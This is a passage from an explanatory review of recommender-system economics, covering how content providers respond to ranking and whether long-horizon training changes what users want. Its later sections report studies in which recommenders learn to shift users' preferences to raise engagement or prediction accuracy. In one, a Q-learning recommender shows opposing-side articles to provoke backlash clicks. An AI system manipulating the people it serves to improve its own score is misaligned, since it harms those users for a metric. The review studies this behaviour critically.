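But a platform may not need exact thresholds. It could vary how much exposure similar providers get and measure how many are still active months later. That would give the probability that a provider with a given audience size stays on the platform, which Zhan and colleagues' suggested correction to EcoAgent requires. Kwai's engineers have measured a related effect, how likes and comments change the chance that a creator posts again.

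All these simulations also leave out new providers. The set of providers can only shrink, which exaggerates the value of preventing an exit. On a real platform, somebody else may start making chess videos soon after the first chess channel closes. Huttenlocher and colleagues find that a slow inflow of new users doesn't change their main results much, but new creators could matter more because they can replace the ones who left.

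Newcomers also need viewers, and a policy of keeping existing providers can leave too few for them. In the skewed simulation, the 42 providers who survived under matching needed at least 3,360 of the roughly 4,500 recommendations per period, while the 34.4 who survived under the myopic recommender needed about 2,750. That left room for about 14 more providers at the same threshold under matching, and about 22 under the myopic recommender. If the newcomers were better than the providers they replaced, users might be worse off under matching, even though it prevented more exits. The effect on users would also depend on what the surviving providers chose to make, which these comparisons hold fixed or reduce to a simple rule.

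## What do providers make when a recommender decides who is seen?

A provider that stays on a platform can still respond to the recommender by changing what it makes. Suppose 100 users each want videos about either cooking or chess, and two channels each choose one of these subjects. The recommender shows each user only videos on the subject she wants. If both channels choose the same subject, the recommender splits that subject's audience evenly between them, and the other users watch nothing.

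| What the channels make | Viewers if 60 want cooking and 40 want chess | Viewers if 70 want cooking and 30 want chess |
|---|---|---|
| Both make cooking videos | 30 each | 35 each |
| One makes cooking, one makes chess | 60 and 40 | 70 and 30 |
| Both make chess videos | 20 each | 15 each |

If 60 of 100 viewers like cooking and 40 like chess, two cooking channels would get 30 viewers each. Either could get 40 by switching to chess, so the two channels end up serving different tastes. If the split is 70/30, each cooking channel gets 35 viewers, more than the 30 it would get from chess, so both make cooking videos and neither serves the chess fans.

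If m is the share of users who want the majority subject, two channels will both choose it when m/2 is greater than 1 − m, or when m is above two-thirds. Adding channels helps the minority because it makes the majority subject more crowded. With n channels, no channel covers the minority subject only if m is above n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten channels.

The example leaves out quality, production costs and videos that appeal to both groups. Economists and computer scientists have built models that include these, and some of the answers change.

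### When providers specialise

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, describe each user and each item by a list of numbers, as YouTube's REINFORCE recommender does. The direction of an item's list is its genre, and the length is its quality. The recommender shows each user the item whose list has the largest product with hers. A provider who makes item p earns

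$$\text{profit} = \text{users won} - \lVert p \rVert^{k}$$

where ‖p‖ is the item's quality and k, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality.

Suppose one user likes only comedy and another likes only drama, and a film's cost is the length of its (comedy, drama) vector raised to the power k. A film with one unit of a single genre costs 1, so two separate films cost 2. A film with one unit of each genre has length √2 and costs 2^(k/2), which is 1.41 when k is 1, 2 when k is 2, and 2.83 when k is 3. Providers all make the same blend of comedy and drama when k is below 2, but when k is above 2 they make different blends, some closer to comedy and some closer to drama.

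For two equally large groups of users whose tastes are at an angle θ to each other, the threshold is

$$k^{*} = \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

This gives 2 for tastes with nothing in common (90 degrees), 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees. Providers therefore have little reason to specialise when users' tastes are similar.

The number of providers doesn't affect this threshold, although it mattered in the cooking and chess example. Providers here also compete on quality, and each spends less on it when there are more rivals. The lower spending cancels the effect of the added competition, so an item of a given quality has the same chance of winning a user however many rivals it has.

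Convergence is also less harsh on minorities in this model. When all providers make the same genre, that genre maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' values. The logarithm falls without limit as a value approaches zero, so the common genre must give every user some value. Specialisation also weakens competition. With two providers and two users who have nothing in common, each provider earns a profit of 1 − 2/k, which is zero at the threshold and 0.5 when k is 4. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that weaker competition could lower quality, but leave the overall effect on users to later work.

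They also estimated the threshold from users' tastes in the MovieLens ratings dataset. It generally fell as they used more numbers to describe those tastes, so a platform with a more detailed picture of its users gives providers more reason to specialise. Whether real providers are above or below the threshold depends on k, which nobody has measured.

### How the recommender's settings change the target

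Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, hold quality constant and ask how the recommender's settings affect the genre that providers choose. Like YouTube's, their recommender uses a softmax to turn each item's match score for a user into a probability of being shown, but it first divides every score by a *temperature*, τ (tau). When τ is near zero, the recommender almost always shows the best match, and when τ is high, it shows items nearly at random.

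Suppose half of the users like only comedy, half like only drama, and nine of ten providers make an even blend of the two. The blend has a match of 0.71 with every user, while a pure comedy has a match of 1 with comedy fans and 0 with drama fans. If the tenth provider also makes the blend, it gets 10% of showings. If it makes a pure comedy, it gets 34% when τ is 0.1, but only 9% when τ is 1. At the higher τ, the recommender finds comedy fans less precisely, so a provider gains less by making something just for them.

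Hron and colleagues proved that if τ is high enough, providers have almost nothing to gain by moving away from the average user's taste. They then computed what providers would make for the users of MovieLens and the music site LastFM. At τ = 1, providers crowded together whether there were 10 or 100.

Exploration can raise τ, so Hron and colleagues warn that a lot of it may encourage broad, uniform content. Their warning differs from the result of Su and colleagues' experiments, in which exploration enlarged the discoverable catalogue, because the recommender in Hron and colleagues' model is given how well every item suits every user. Exploration therefore adds no information and only makes its choices less targeted. Su and colleagues' reserved slots, by contrast, tested new videos on people who had watched similar ones, which probably makes niche videos more rewarding to produce.

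A more detailed recommender doesn't necessarily help minorities. In the MovieLens data, where 71% of users are men, describing tastes with 50 numbers instead of 3 moved the computed items closer to men's predicted tastes.

### Clickbait and quality

Providers can also win attention with tricks that users dislike. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each provider choose an amount of quality, q, and an amount of trickery, g, such as a sensational headline. In their main example,

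$$\text{engagement} = q + g,\qquad \text{cost} = q + c\,g,\qquad \text{user's benefit} = q - \frac{g}{t} + a$$

Tricks and quality raise engagement equally, but tricks take less effort because c is below 1. The number t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and a is her benefit from an item made with no effort. The recommender shows her the most engaging item whose benefit to her is at least zero.

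When t = 1, a = 1 and tricks are free, a provider who makes an item of quality q can add tricks up to g = q + 1 before the user refuses it. Competition pushes every provider to that limit, so the user's benefit is zero. If the platform recommended items at random, providers would invest in neither quality nor tricks, and the user's benefit would be 1. Ranking by engagement therefore leaves the user worse off than random recommendations, even though providers invest in quality. The result holds whenever a is positive and all users are equally tolerant. With two kinds of user, either policy can be better.

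More surprisingly, quality can fall when tricks take more effort. Winning the user is worth 1, so no provider puts in more effort than that. With g = q + 1, the total effort is q + c(q + 1), so quality can't exceed (1 − c)/(1 + c). This limit is 1 when tricks take no effort and a third when c is 0.5, because providers have to match their rivals' tricks and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking metrics, which would save providers the effort of learning how to game them.

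That advice depends on the strong assumption that users can tell how much they will benefit before they watch. In the model, tricks work only if the content is good enough to make up for them. Real clickbait often works because people can't tell whether it is worth their time until they have clicked. In that case, providers might use more tricks if tricks were easier to produce.

Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality when users differ a lot in their tolerance. Each provider then aims at one group and invests little, because it can win at most that group. If all users are equally tolerant, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

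The model also predicts that items with more tricks tend to be higher in quality. Immorlica and colleagues checked this in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, measuring tricks by how angry a tweet's author seemed and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality, since an angry post may attract likes because it is angry.

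### When the recommender keeps learning

Those three models all use a fixed recommender. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies one that keeps learning. Each provider makes a new item at every step, and the platform chooses whom to recommend before it knows how good the new items are. A provider therefore benefits from making a good item only through later recommendations.

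The platform uses a standard learning algorithm that gradually shifts recommendations towards providers whose past items did well. Its learning rate, η (eta), sets how strongly each new result counts. Hu and colleagues prove that with one such algorithm, called LinHedge, a provider's effort at step t is at most

$$\left(\eta_{t+1}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

where δ (delta) is the provider's own discount factor and k again sets how steeply costs rise. (Exploration lowers the limit further.) Designers usually let the learning rate shrink over time, often in proportion to 1/√t, so that recommendations settle down. With η = 1/√t, δ = 0.9 and k = 2, effort can't exceed about 0.09 after 10,000 steps or 0.009 after a million. An effort of 1 would cost as much as one recommendation is worth. By then one more good video hardly changes the platform's view of its maker, so the provider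 has little reason to make it good.

Hu and colleagues propose algorithms that punish providers for low-quality items by withholding recommendations, and prove that providers' effort then doesn't fade. A platform could also avoid this particular decline in effort by keeping its learning rate high, but its recommendations would then swing with every new item.

None of the four models includes a recommender trained for long-run engagement. Spotify's 60-day reward favours podcasts that listeners stick with, so it may encourage podcasters to make shows that people come back to. But the Spotify tests only measured listeners' behaviour, so they don't show whether podcasters changed what they made.

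### How much real providers respond

Several platforms have tested whether providers post more when they get more attention. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in 2021. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of a randomly chosen third by 16. These users averaged 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. In the following two weeks, they spent six more minutes on Twitter, an increase of about 1%.

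The averages don't show how uneven the effect was. The median user received eight reactions in both groups, so the boost did little for most people. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one extra reaction led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on the site, and each of the top 1% to spend more than two extra minutes. Extra reactions also led people to post more, and this effect was proportionally larger than the effect on how often they liked other people's posts. The 1% result doesn't predict what would happen if everyone were boosted, because multiplying every score by 16 would leave the ranking unchanged.

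Facebook found a smaller response in posting. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that showed posts from a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. These producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group, and they posted 0.19% more. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) summarises an earlier Facebook experiment that encouraged users to give more feedback, in which 10% more feedback led to 0.7% more posts. Relative to the increase in likes or feedback, posting rose about ten times as much in the earlier experiment. The two experiments changed feedback in different ways and may have reached different kinds of people, so the size of the effect on Facebook remains uncertain.

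Lada and colleagues used their experiment to predict which producers respond most. Facebook then built the predictions into its feed ranking to maximise the feed's total discounted value to all users. Suppose two users would each get a value of 0.8 from producer 1, who will post nothing next week, and 0.5 from producer 2, who will post next week only if somebody engages with him today. Showing both users producer 1 is worth 1.6 in total. Showing one of them producer 2 instead is worth 0.8 + 0.5 today and, with a discount factor of 0.9, 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5) next week, for a total of 2.2. This objective includes the benefit to other users, which a long-horizon recommender for one user leaves out. Facebook pursued it with an experiment and ordinary prediction models, without reinforcement learning.

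However, the predictions are imprecise. When Lada and colleagues split producers by the most important characteristic in their model, posting rose by 1.5% (±1.1 points) in the more responsive group and by 0.11% (±0.17 points) in the other.

Srinivasan's work suggests that attention leads people to post more, and that the first few reactions matter most. On Reddit, a site of mostly anonymous forums, people whose posts reached the top fifth for attention posted 183% more per day over the next month than comparable people whose posts did not. The first 20 upvotes made a large difference, and the next 200 added much less. In a sample of 9,000 TikTok users, the increase in posting was 190%. These are observational comparisons, so some of the difference may reflect what made the posts successful rather than the attention itself.

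Srinivasan also ran a randomised experiment, using AI to write comments on Reddit posts. Receiving three comments led people to write 15% more posts over the next week. Six comments had no effect on average, partly because other users were more likely to downvote them or accuse their authors of being bots. The experiment shows that a little attention can encourage posting, but it is a poor test of whether more attention has a smaller effect.

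If the first reactions do matter most, a platform gains by spreading some attention widely. The greater effect of first reactions would also support EcoAgent's assumption that the same feedback raises satisfaction more for a provider who has had little. Srinivasan shows in a model that a platform can then benefit from showing users some posts they dislike, because the attention brings in producers who also make good ones. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a platform funded by advertising, even when the platform knows exactly how good each item is.

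LinkedIn has tested a similar ranking change. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes an experiment that divided users into clusters, each with one creator and that creator's connections. In the treated clusters, LinkedIn changed the connections' feeds to account for how much feedback matters to creators. A simple version of the method increased the number of retained creators by 5.26%. This is more direct evidence of creator retention than Kwai's count of daily uploaders.

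None of these experiments tested a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, so they show how supply responds to attention and ranking in general. They also mostly measure how much people post or how long they stay. They can't show whether providers converge on the majority's taste or use more clickbait, which is what the models are about.

### When a platform changes its goal

A change in what the platform rewards is a better test of what providers choose to make, but most of the evidence is anecdotal. Hron and colleagues cite press reports about Facebook's 2018 change to its main feed. Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, warned that the new ranking was boosting junk and divisive content. In Poland, negative political messaging increased after the change. These accounts fit the idea that providers make what the ranking rewards, but there is no comparison group, so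 we can't tell whether Polish politics would have become more negative anyway.

YouTube once counted clicks as part of its ranking goal, which rewarded sensational titles and thumbnails. Its later emphasis on watch time reduces the reward for a click that leads to ten seconds of viewing. But it still leaves an incentive for tricks because, as Immorlica and colleagues explain, a provider can increase watch time either with more substance or with "moreish" material that people keep watching after they have stopped enjoying it. This is a prediction about incentives, not a measurement of how much of each kind YouTube's creators made after the change.

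### Cheap items and AI-generated supply

Generative AI lets one person produce hundreds of videos in the time it used to take to make one. In the cooking and chess example, this could help users with minority tastes, because with 100 channels, a taste shared by 1% of users is enough to attract a channel.

Quality could rise or fall. In the simplest case that Jagadeesan and colleagues analyse, with one user and k = 2, the best item available has an average quality of 0.8 when there are two providers. With a very large number of providers, the average falls to 0.67, because each provider expects to win less often and so spends less. But if AI also halved the cost of making an item of any given quality, the average would rise to 0.94. The effect on quality therefore depends largely on whether AI makes good items cheaper or only makes poor ones easier to produce.

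*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) examines whether a platform can correct the mix of items by paying creators. In its model, some creators always use AI once it is available to everyone, and none strictly prefers to work by hand. Suppose a perfectly trained AI model would produce 70% comedy and 30% science, but the real one produces 80% and 20%. The paper proves that no payment scheme of the kind it studies, which combines a fixed payment with a minimum standard, can bring the platform's mix to exactly 70/30. The proof doesn't establish how far off the mix will be, so the distortion might be too small to matter.

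Platforms have also started to change their rankings and payments. The online video news site Tubefilter reports that YouTube doesn't want creators to earn money from "mass-produced or repetitive" content. In October 2026, YouTube announced a new ranking for Shorts, its short videos. It favours original videos and reduces the reach of low-effort copies of other creators' work, according to Oberoi (2026, *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*). Reused clips can still do well if the creator adds commentary, editing or a story, and creators who cut clips from their own longer videos probably won't lose reach. Hutchinson (2026, *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*) expects accounts that collect other people's videos to lose reach. Meta and X have recently made similar changes (MediaPost, 2026, *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality*).

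This resembles the punishment that Hu and colleagues recommend, but providers can respond to it only if they know whether it applies to them and how long it lasts. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, reports that YouTube gave no start date, no period after which a channel can recover, and no screen where a channel can see its status. Lada and colleagues argue that creators won't invest in good work unless they can roughly predict the audience it will get. The change also targets copying rather than AI-generated videos. Someone who generates a hundred new videos a day isn't reposting anybody's work, so a rule against copies could make generated videos more attractive to people who used to repost.

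YouTube is meanwhile making generated videos easier to produce. Tubefilter reports that Google is bringing its video generator, Veo 3, to Shorts, which averages 200 billion views a day. Creators still decide what to make with it. A platform that generated the items itself would have no providers to keep or encourage, and it could train the generator directly on watch time or return visits. What gets made would then no longer depend on providers' incentives, as it does in all of these models.

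## Does training for the long run change what users want?

What people watch can change what they like. A recommender trained for long-run engagement earns more reward if it moves users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Most models of how providers decide what to make leave this out, because they treat users' tastes as fixed.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the posts in a varied feed but, at first, only 20% of angry political posts. After seeing ten political posts, she comes to like them and clicks on 60%. Over 30 posts, the varied feed gets 9 clicks and the political feed gets 14, with 2 from the first ten posts and 12 from the next twenty. A myopic recommender chooses the varied feed because its initial click rate is higher. A long-horizon recommender that accurately predicts how her taste will change chooses the political feed at any discount factor above about 0.88 per post.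 This can happen without anyone intending it, because the objective rewards clicks and changing what she likes can produce more of them.

A myopic recommender can change her taste too. If she had started out clicking on 35% of political posts, it would have shown her those posts and her taste would have shifted just as much. But only a long-horizon recommender will give up clicks now to change her taste in a way that brings more clicks later.

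### Changing the users to improve the score

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can get better at predicting clicks in two ways. It can improve its predictions, or it can change its users so that they are easier to predict, either by altering their interests or by driving some of them away. Suppose a recommender predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for 50 users and 50% of the time for another 50, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If half of the unpredictable users quit, accuracy rises to about 77% even though the model is no better. (A recommender rewarded for total watch time would usually lose by driving people away, so that part of the incentive depends on the reward being accuracy or an average over the users who remain.)

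Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if training wouldn't lead a recommender to act on it, and *revealed* if it would. Myopic training should hide any incentive to change users, because the benefit comes later. They tested this in a simple game where a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The average reward per step is 0 for always cooperating and −0.5 for always defecting. A program trained with a discount factor of 0 should defect, because only the immediate reward counts, and under ordinary REINFORCE it almost always did.

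The outcome changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Programs that happened to cooperate scored higher, so cooperation often spread, although each program was still training only for its immediate reward. A company does something similar when it runs two recommenders for several weeks and keeps the one with better retention. A version that happens to shift users' tastes in a way that raises retention could win, even if it was trained only for immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues didn't study such tests, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that setting the discount factor to 0 may not be enough to keep a recommender from shifting users' tastes.

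They also built a simulated news service in which the recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article each type of user will click. The simulation assumes that showing an article always increases interest in its topic, and that users become more or less loyal depending on how much they like the top article. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. The additional shifts from population-based training appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit them. The rules of the simulation guarantee that interests and loyalty will change, so the experiment shows only how the training method affects the speed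 and size of the change.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different group of users at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the small game but failed in the news simulation.

### Showing people the other side first

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a causal definition of *user tampering*. A recommendation can raise later rewards by adding to the record of the user's clicks, which helps the platform choose what to show next, or by changing her preferences, which then changes what she clicks. A recommender tampers with users if it exploits this effect on preferences, meaning that in at least one situation it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect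 preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that shows a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five types of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The crucial assumption is a backlash effect, in which an article from the opposing side raises the user's chance of clicking on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 75%. They took the idea from research on social media users but say their version is greatly simplified.

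If each opposing article multiplied the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking a left-wing article by 1.1 (a made-up rate), seven of them would raise it from 40% to the limit. Those seven would get an average of 0.7 clicks in total, and the 23 left-wing articles shown afterwards would get about 17. Showing her 30 left-wing articles instead would get only 12.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning. For every type of user except the centrist, it learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's political side. It then showed mostly articles from the other side in the second quarter, and articles from the user's own side in the second half. It did the same with four types of user that were absent from its training.

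A much cruder policy, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the manipulative policy even though a far less manipulative one was about as good. At least in this simulation, then, avoiding manipulation would reduce engagement very little. They chose a simple version of Q-learning that is mathematically guaranteed to reach the best policy. The neural networks that platforms use have no such guarantee and might never find a three-stage plan.

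### A model in which tastes drift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that platforms forecast how a recommender would change people's preferences before deploying it, and penalise unwanted changes during training. They tested this on simulated users whose tastes adapt to what they see.

In the simulation, every taste and every item is a direction on a circle. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at 90 degrees and −1 for the exact opposite. The user picks an item from each list with probability proportional to

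$$(\text{item's share of the list}) \times e^{\beta\cos\theta}$$

where θ is the angle between the item and her taste, and β sets how consistently she picks what she likes.

Some tastes are easier to serve because β varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Suppose half of a list matches the user's taste perfectly and the other half is at 90° to it. A user at 80° picks a matching item 73% of the time, while a user at 270° does so 98% of the time. The regions around the two peaks are *attractors*, since a recommender can get more engagement from users whose tastes are there.

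Carroll and colleagues model users who change their tastes to suit what they expect to see, a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. A user favours tastes that future lists will satisfy, but she gives nine-tenths of the weight to her present taste. She also exaggerates whatever is already common, so after a list with 60% drama and 40% comedy, she expects future lists to contain about 77% drama.

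All users start with tastes near 130°. The weaker attractor is 50 degrees away, and the stronger one, at 270°, is 140 degrees away. A user who moves all the way to 270° will happily choose items that would have scored about −0.77 under her original taste.

### Forecasting preferences from a log

A real platform can observe what users choose but not their tastes, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer tastes from histories of recommended lists and users' choices. The network estimates how likely each possible taste is at the next step, and an assumed formula converts these estimates into a prediction of the user's next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the platform has the recommender produce a list, uses the network to simulate the user's choice, adds both to the user's history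 and repeats the process.

The network's predictions were almost as good as those of a method that knew the true rules by which tastes changed. They held up when the assumed choice formula was somewhat wrong but got worse when the errors were larger. The training data also helped, because it was far more varied than a commercial platform's log. In half of the histories, each list was drawn at random from a set of options, and in the other half the recommender showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time.

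A platform that can forecast a change in a user's taste still needs a way to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues compare it with two reference points, the user's initial taste and her "natural" preference shift, which is how her taste would have developed if she could consider all the available content for herself. Nobody can observe the natural shift, so they approximate it with a recommender that ignores her history and shows her a random selection. With this recommender, most simulated users drifted towards 80°. The myopic recommender pulled some of them the other way, towards 270°, and the one trained by reinforcement learning pulled them there much more strongly.

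The penalised version maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\,r_t(u_t) + r_t(u_0) + r_t(u_t^{\text{natural}})\,\right]$$

where r_t(u) is the engagement that the item chosen at step t would bring from someone with taste u. The three tastes are the user's current one, her initial one and the one she would have developed naturally. An item therefore earns a high reward only if it would also have suited the person she was, or the person she would have become under the random recommender.

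| Taste used to judge the chosen items | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current taste (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" taste | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained by reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. An engagement dashboard would show only the engagement score of 7.49, because it measures value by users' current tastes.

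The penalty cut reinforcement learning's engagement by about 30%, to slightly below that of the unpenalised myopic recommender, but raised its score by initial tastes from −0.08 to 6.21. Some of that improvement is inevitable, since the scores in the table measure the same quantities the penalised recommender was trained to maximise. The better test is to make the platform rely on the learned user model. Carroll and colleagues did this by training another penalised recommender entirely on simulated choices from that model. It still scored 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by initial tastes on the "true" simulated users.

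The learned model overestimated the harmful, unpenalised recommender's score by initial tastes, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The model still ranked the penalised recommender well above the unpenalised one, so a platform using it would have chosen correctly between them but underestimated the damage.

These results don't show how often reinforcement learning shifts preferences in practice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning recommender would learn to shift them. They included a taste that yielded very high reward and that users could be moved towards, made tastes adapt to the feed, and trained with a discount factor of 0.99. If β had been the same all around the circle, moving users to 270° would have brought no extra reward.

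### How much room deployed systems have

Many deployed recommenders are trained to maximise reward over only hours or days, so a taste that took a month to develop would add almost nothing to that reward. Kuaishou's retention system can change only how much each predicted reaction counts, so it has no direct way to steer someone towards a particular subject.

Improving an existing policy by only one step, as SlateQ does, gives limited protection against changing what users want. The existing recommender shows people what they click on, so once a user develops a stronger taste for something, it will show them more of it. An item that creates such a taste therefore has a high long-run value, even if nothing in the system plans the later steps.

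Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest limiting long-horizon training to the interests of other parties, such as providers, and using a different method for the part of the system that represents users. In EcoAgent, for example, this would mean keeping the provider's future reward but counting only the user's immediate one. That might weaken the incentive to change what users want but probably wouldn't remove it, because a provider's future audience also depends on what users come to like.

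A recommender can also change how much people use a platform without changing which items they prefer. Spotify's 60-day model directly rewards increased use, since it credits a podcast recommendation for the listening habit that follows. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates habits that the user would be better off without. The simulated user has two decision systems, one that repeats whatever has recently been rewarding and one that plans ahead, and a parameter sets the balance between them. A short session on social media can turn into a long one, which has unpleasant after-effects.

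When the recommender was built only to maximise engagement, most users for whom most content was addictive ended up overusing the platform, while users for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left. Livella and colleagues then added a component that earned reward when users stayed away and lost reward when sessions ran long. This reduced overuse, but many users eventually left altogether. Letting both components learn from every interaction produced steadier, moderate use.

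Both components are bandits, so in this model a harmful habit can form without any planning by the recommender, mainly through the user's own habitual learning. As with Carroll and colleagues' attractors, though, the conclusion depends on an assumption about which content is addictive, and the study uses no data from real people.

### Telling a new taste from a discovered one

Evidence from real users is hard to interpret because a platform's logs can look the same whether the platform changed people's tastes or merely discovered them. Suppose half of all viewers are crime fans who watch a crime drama in 80% of weeks, and the other half watch one in 20% of weeks. Somebody who watched one last week then has a 68% chance of watching one this week, compared with 32% for somebody who didn't. Over two weeks, the same figures would appear if nobody had a fixed taste and last week's viewing made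 people want more. Longer histories can help separate the two explanations, but real tastes vary in far more ways than in this example.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) studies two million Netflix members. It compares how likely a member is to watch a title that Netflix has recommended to her with how likely an average member is to watch it without a recommendation. The paper attributes 51.3% of the gap to Netflix picking people who were already more likely to watch, 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and 41.9% to the extra effect it has on the people Netflix picks. Recommendations therefore strongly influence what members watch that day. The study's model also lets preferences change with viewing history, but Zielnicki and colleagues focused more on tracking those changes than on proving that past viewing caused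 them.

A field experiment on a large short-video platform shows that the distinction can be hard to draw even with random assignment. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign meant to get people off the app at night. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made a randomly chosen group of users more likely to see short videos in which celebrities told them to go to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

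Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender's estimate of how much some users liked celebrity videos had been too low. It had shown them so few that it never got the data to correct the estimate, much like video B in the earlier two-video example. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender went on to show these users more celebrity videos. As evidence, Luo and colleagues cite changes in what the feed contained and differences between users who had previously seen more or fewer of these videos.

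On this reading, the campaign gave the platform more information about its users' tastes without changing them. Some users may still have acquired a taste for celebrity videos by watching the reminders, which would also raise their later use. In both cases, the campaign made the platform better at keeping people up at night, which is an uncomfortable result because it was meant to send them to bed.

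### Experiments on opinions

Political opinions are easier to study because researchers can ask people about them before and after they use a feed. The strongest evidence that a feed changes these opinions comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), who worked independently of the company, randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

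Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The shift was small but visible in individual answers. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't. Party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

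Switching in the opposite direction, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no detectable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts when they turn the algorithm off, so they continue to see the posts. This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on political attitudes, since it only switched the algorithm off.

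The asymmetry may have another cause. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. They had to select it themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure. Even so, the comparison within that group is randomised, so it is good evidence that X's feed changed the opinions of some people who used it.

It is much weaker evidence about long-horizon training. If X's 2023 ranking was myopic, like the code X published in 2025, these opinions shifted as a by-product. It remains unknown whether a long-horizon ranking would have shifted them further.

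Experiments modelled on YouTube have found much weaker effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, and for others the four were evenly split. In the other experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or didn't.

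The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their political attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that a slanted feed quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. But sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result provides little evidence about effects over months or on a small group of especially susceptible people. They also cite a longer study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

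Audits of YouTube point in a similar direction. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports that Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of one audit, said people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. Liu and colleagues describe another audit, which gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too. But automated accounts have no tastes to change, so these audits show what the recommender supplies, not how it affects viewers.

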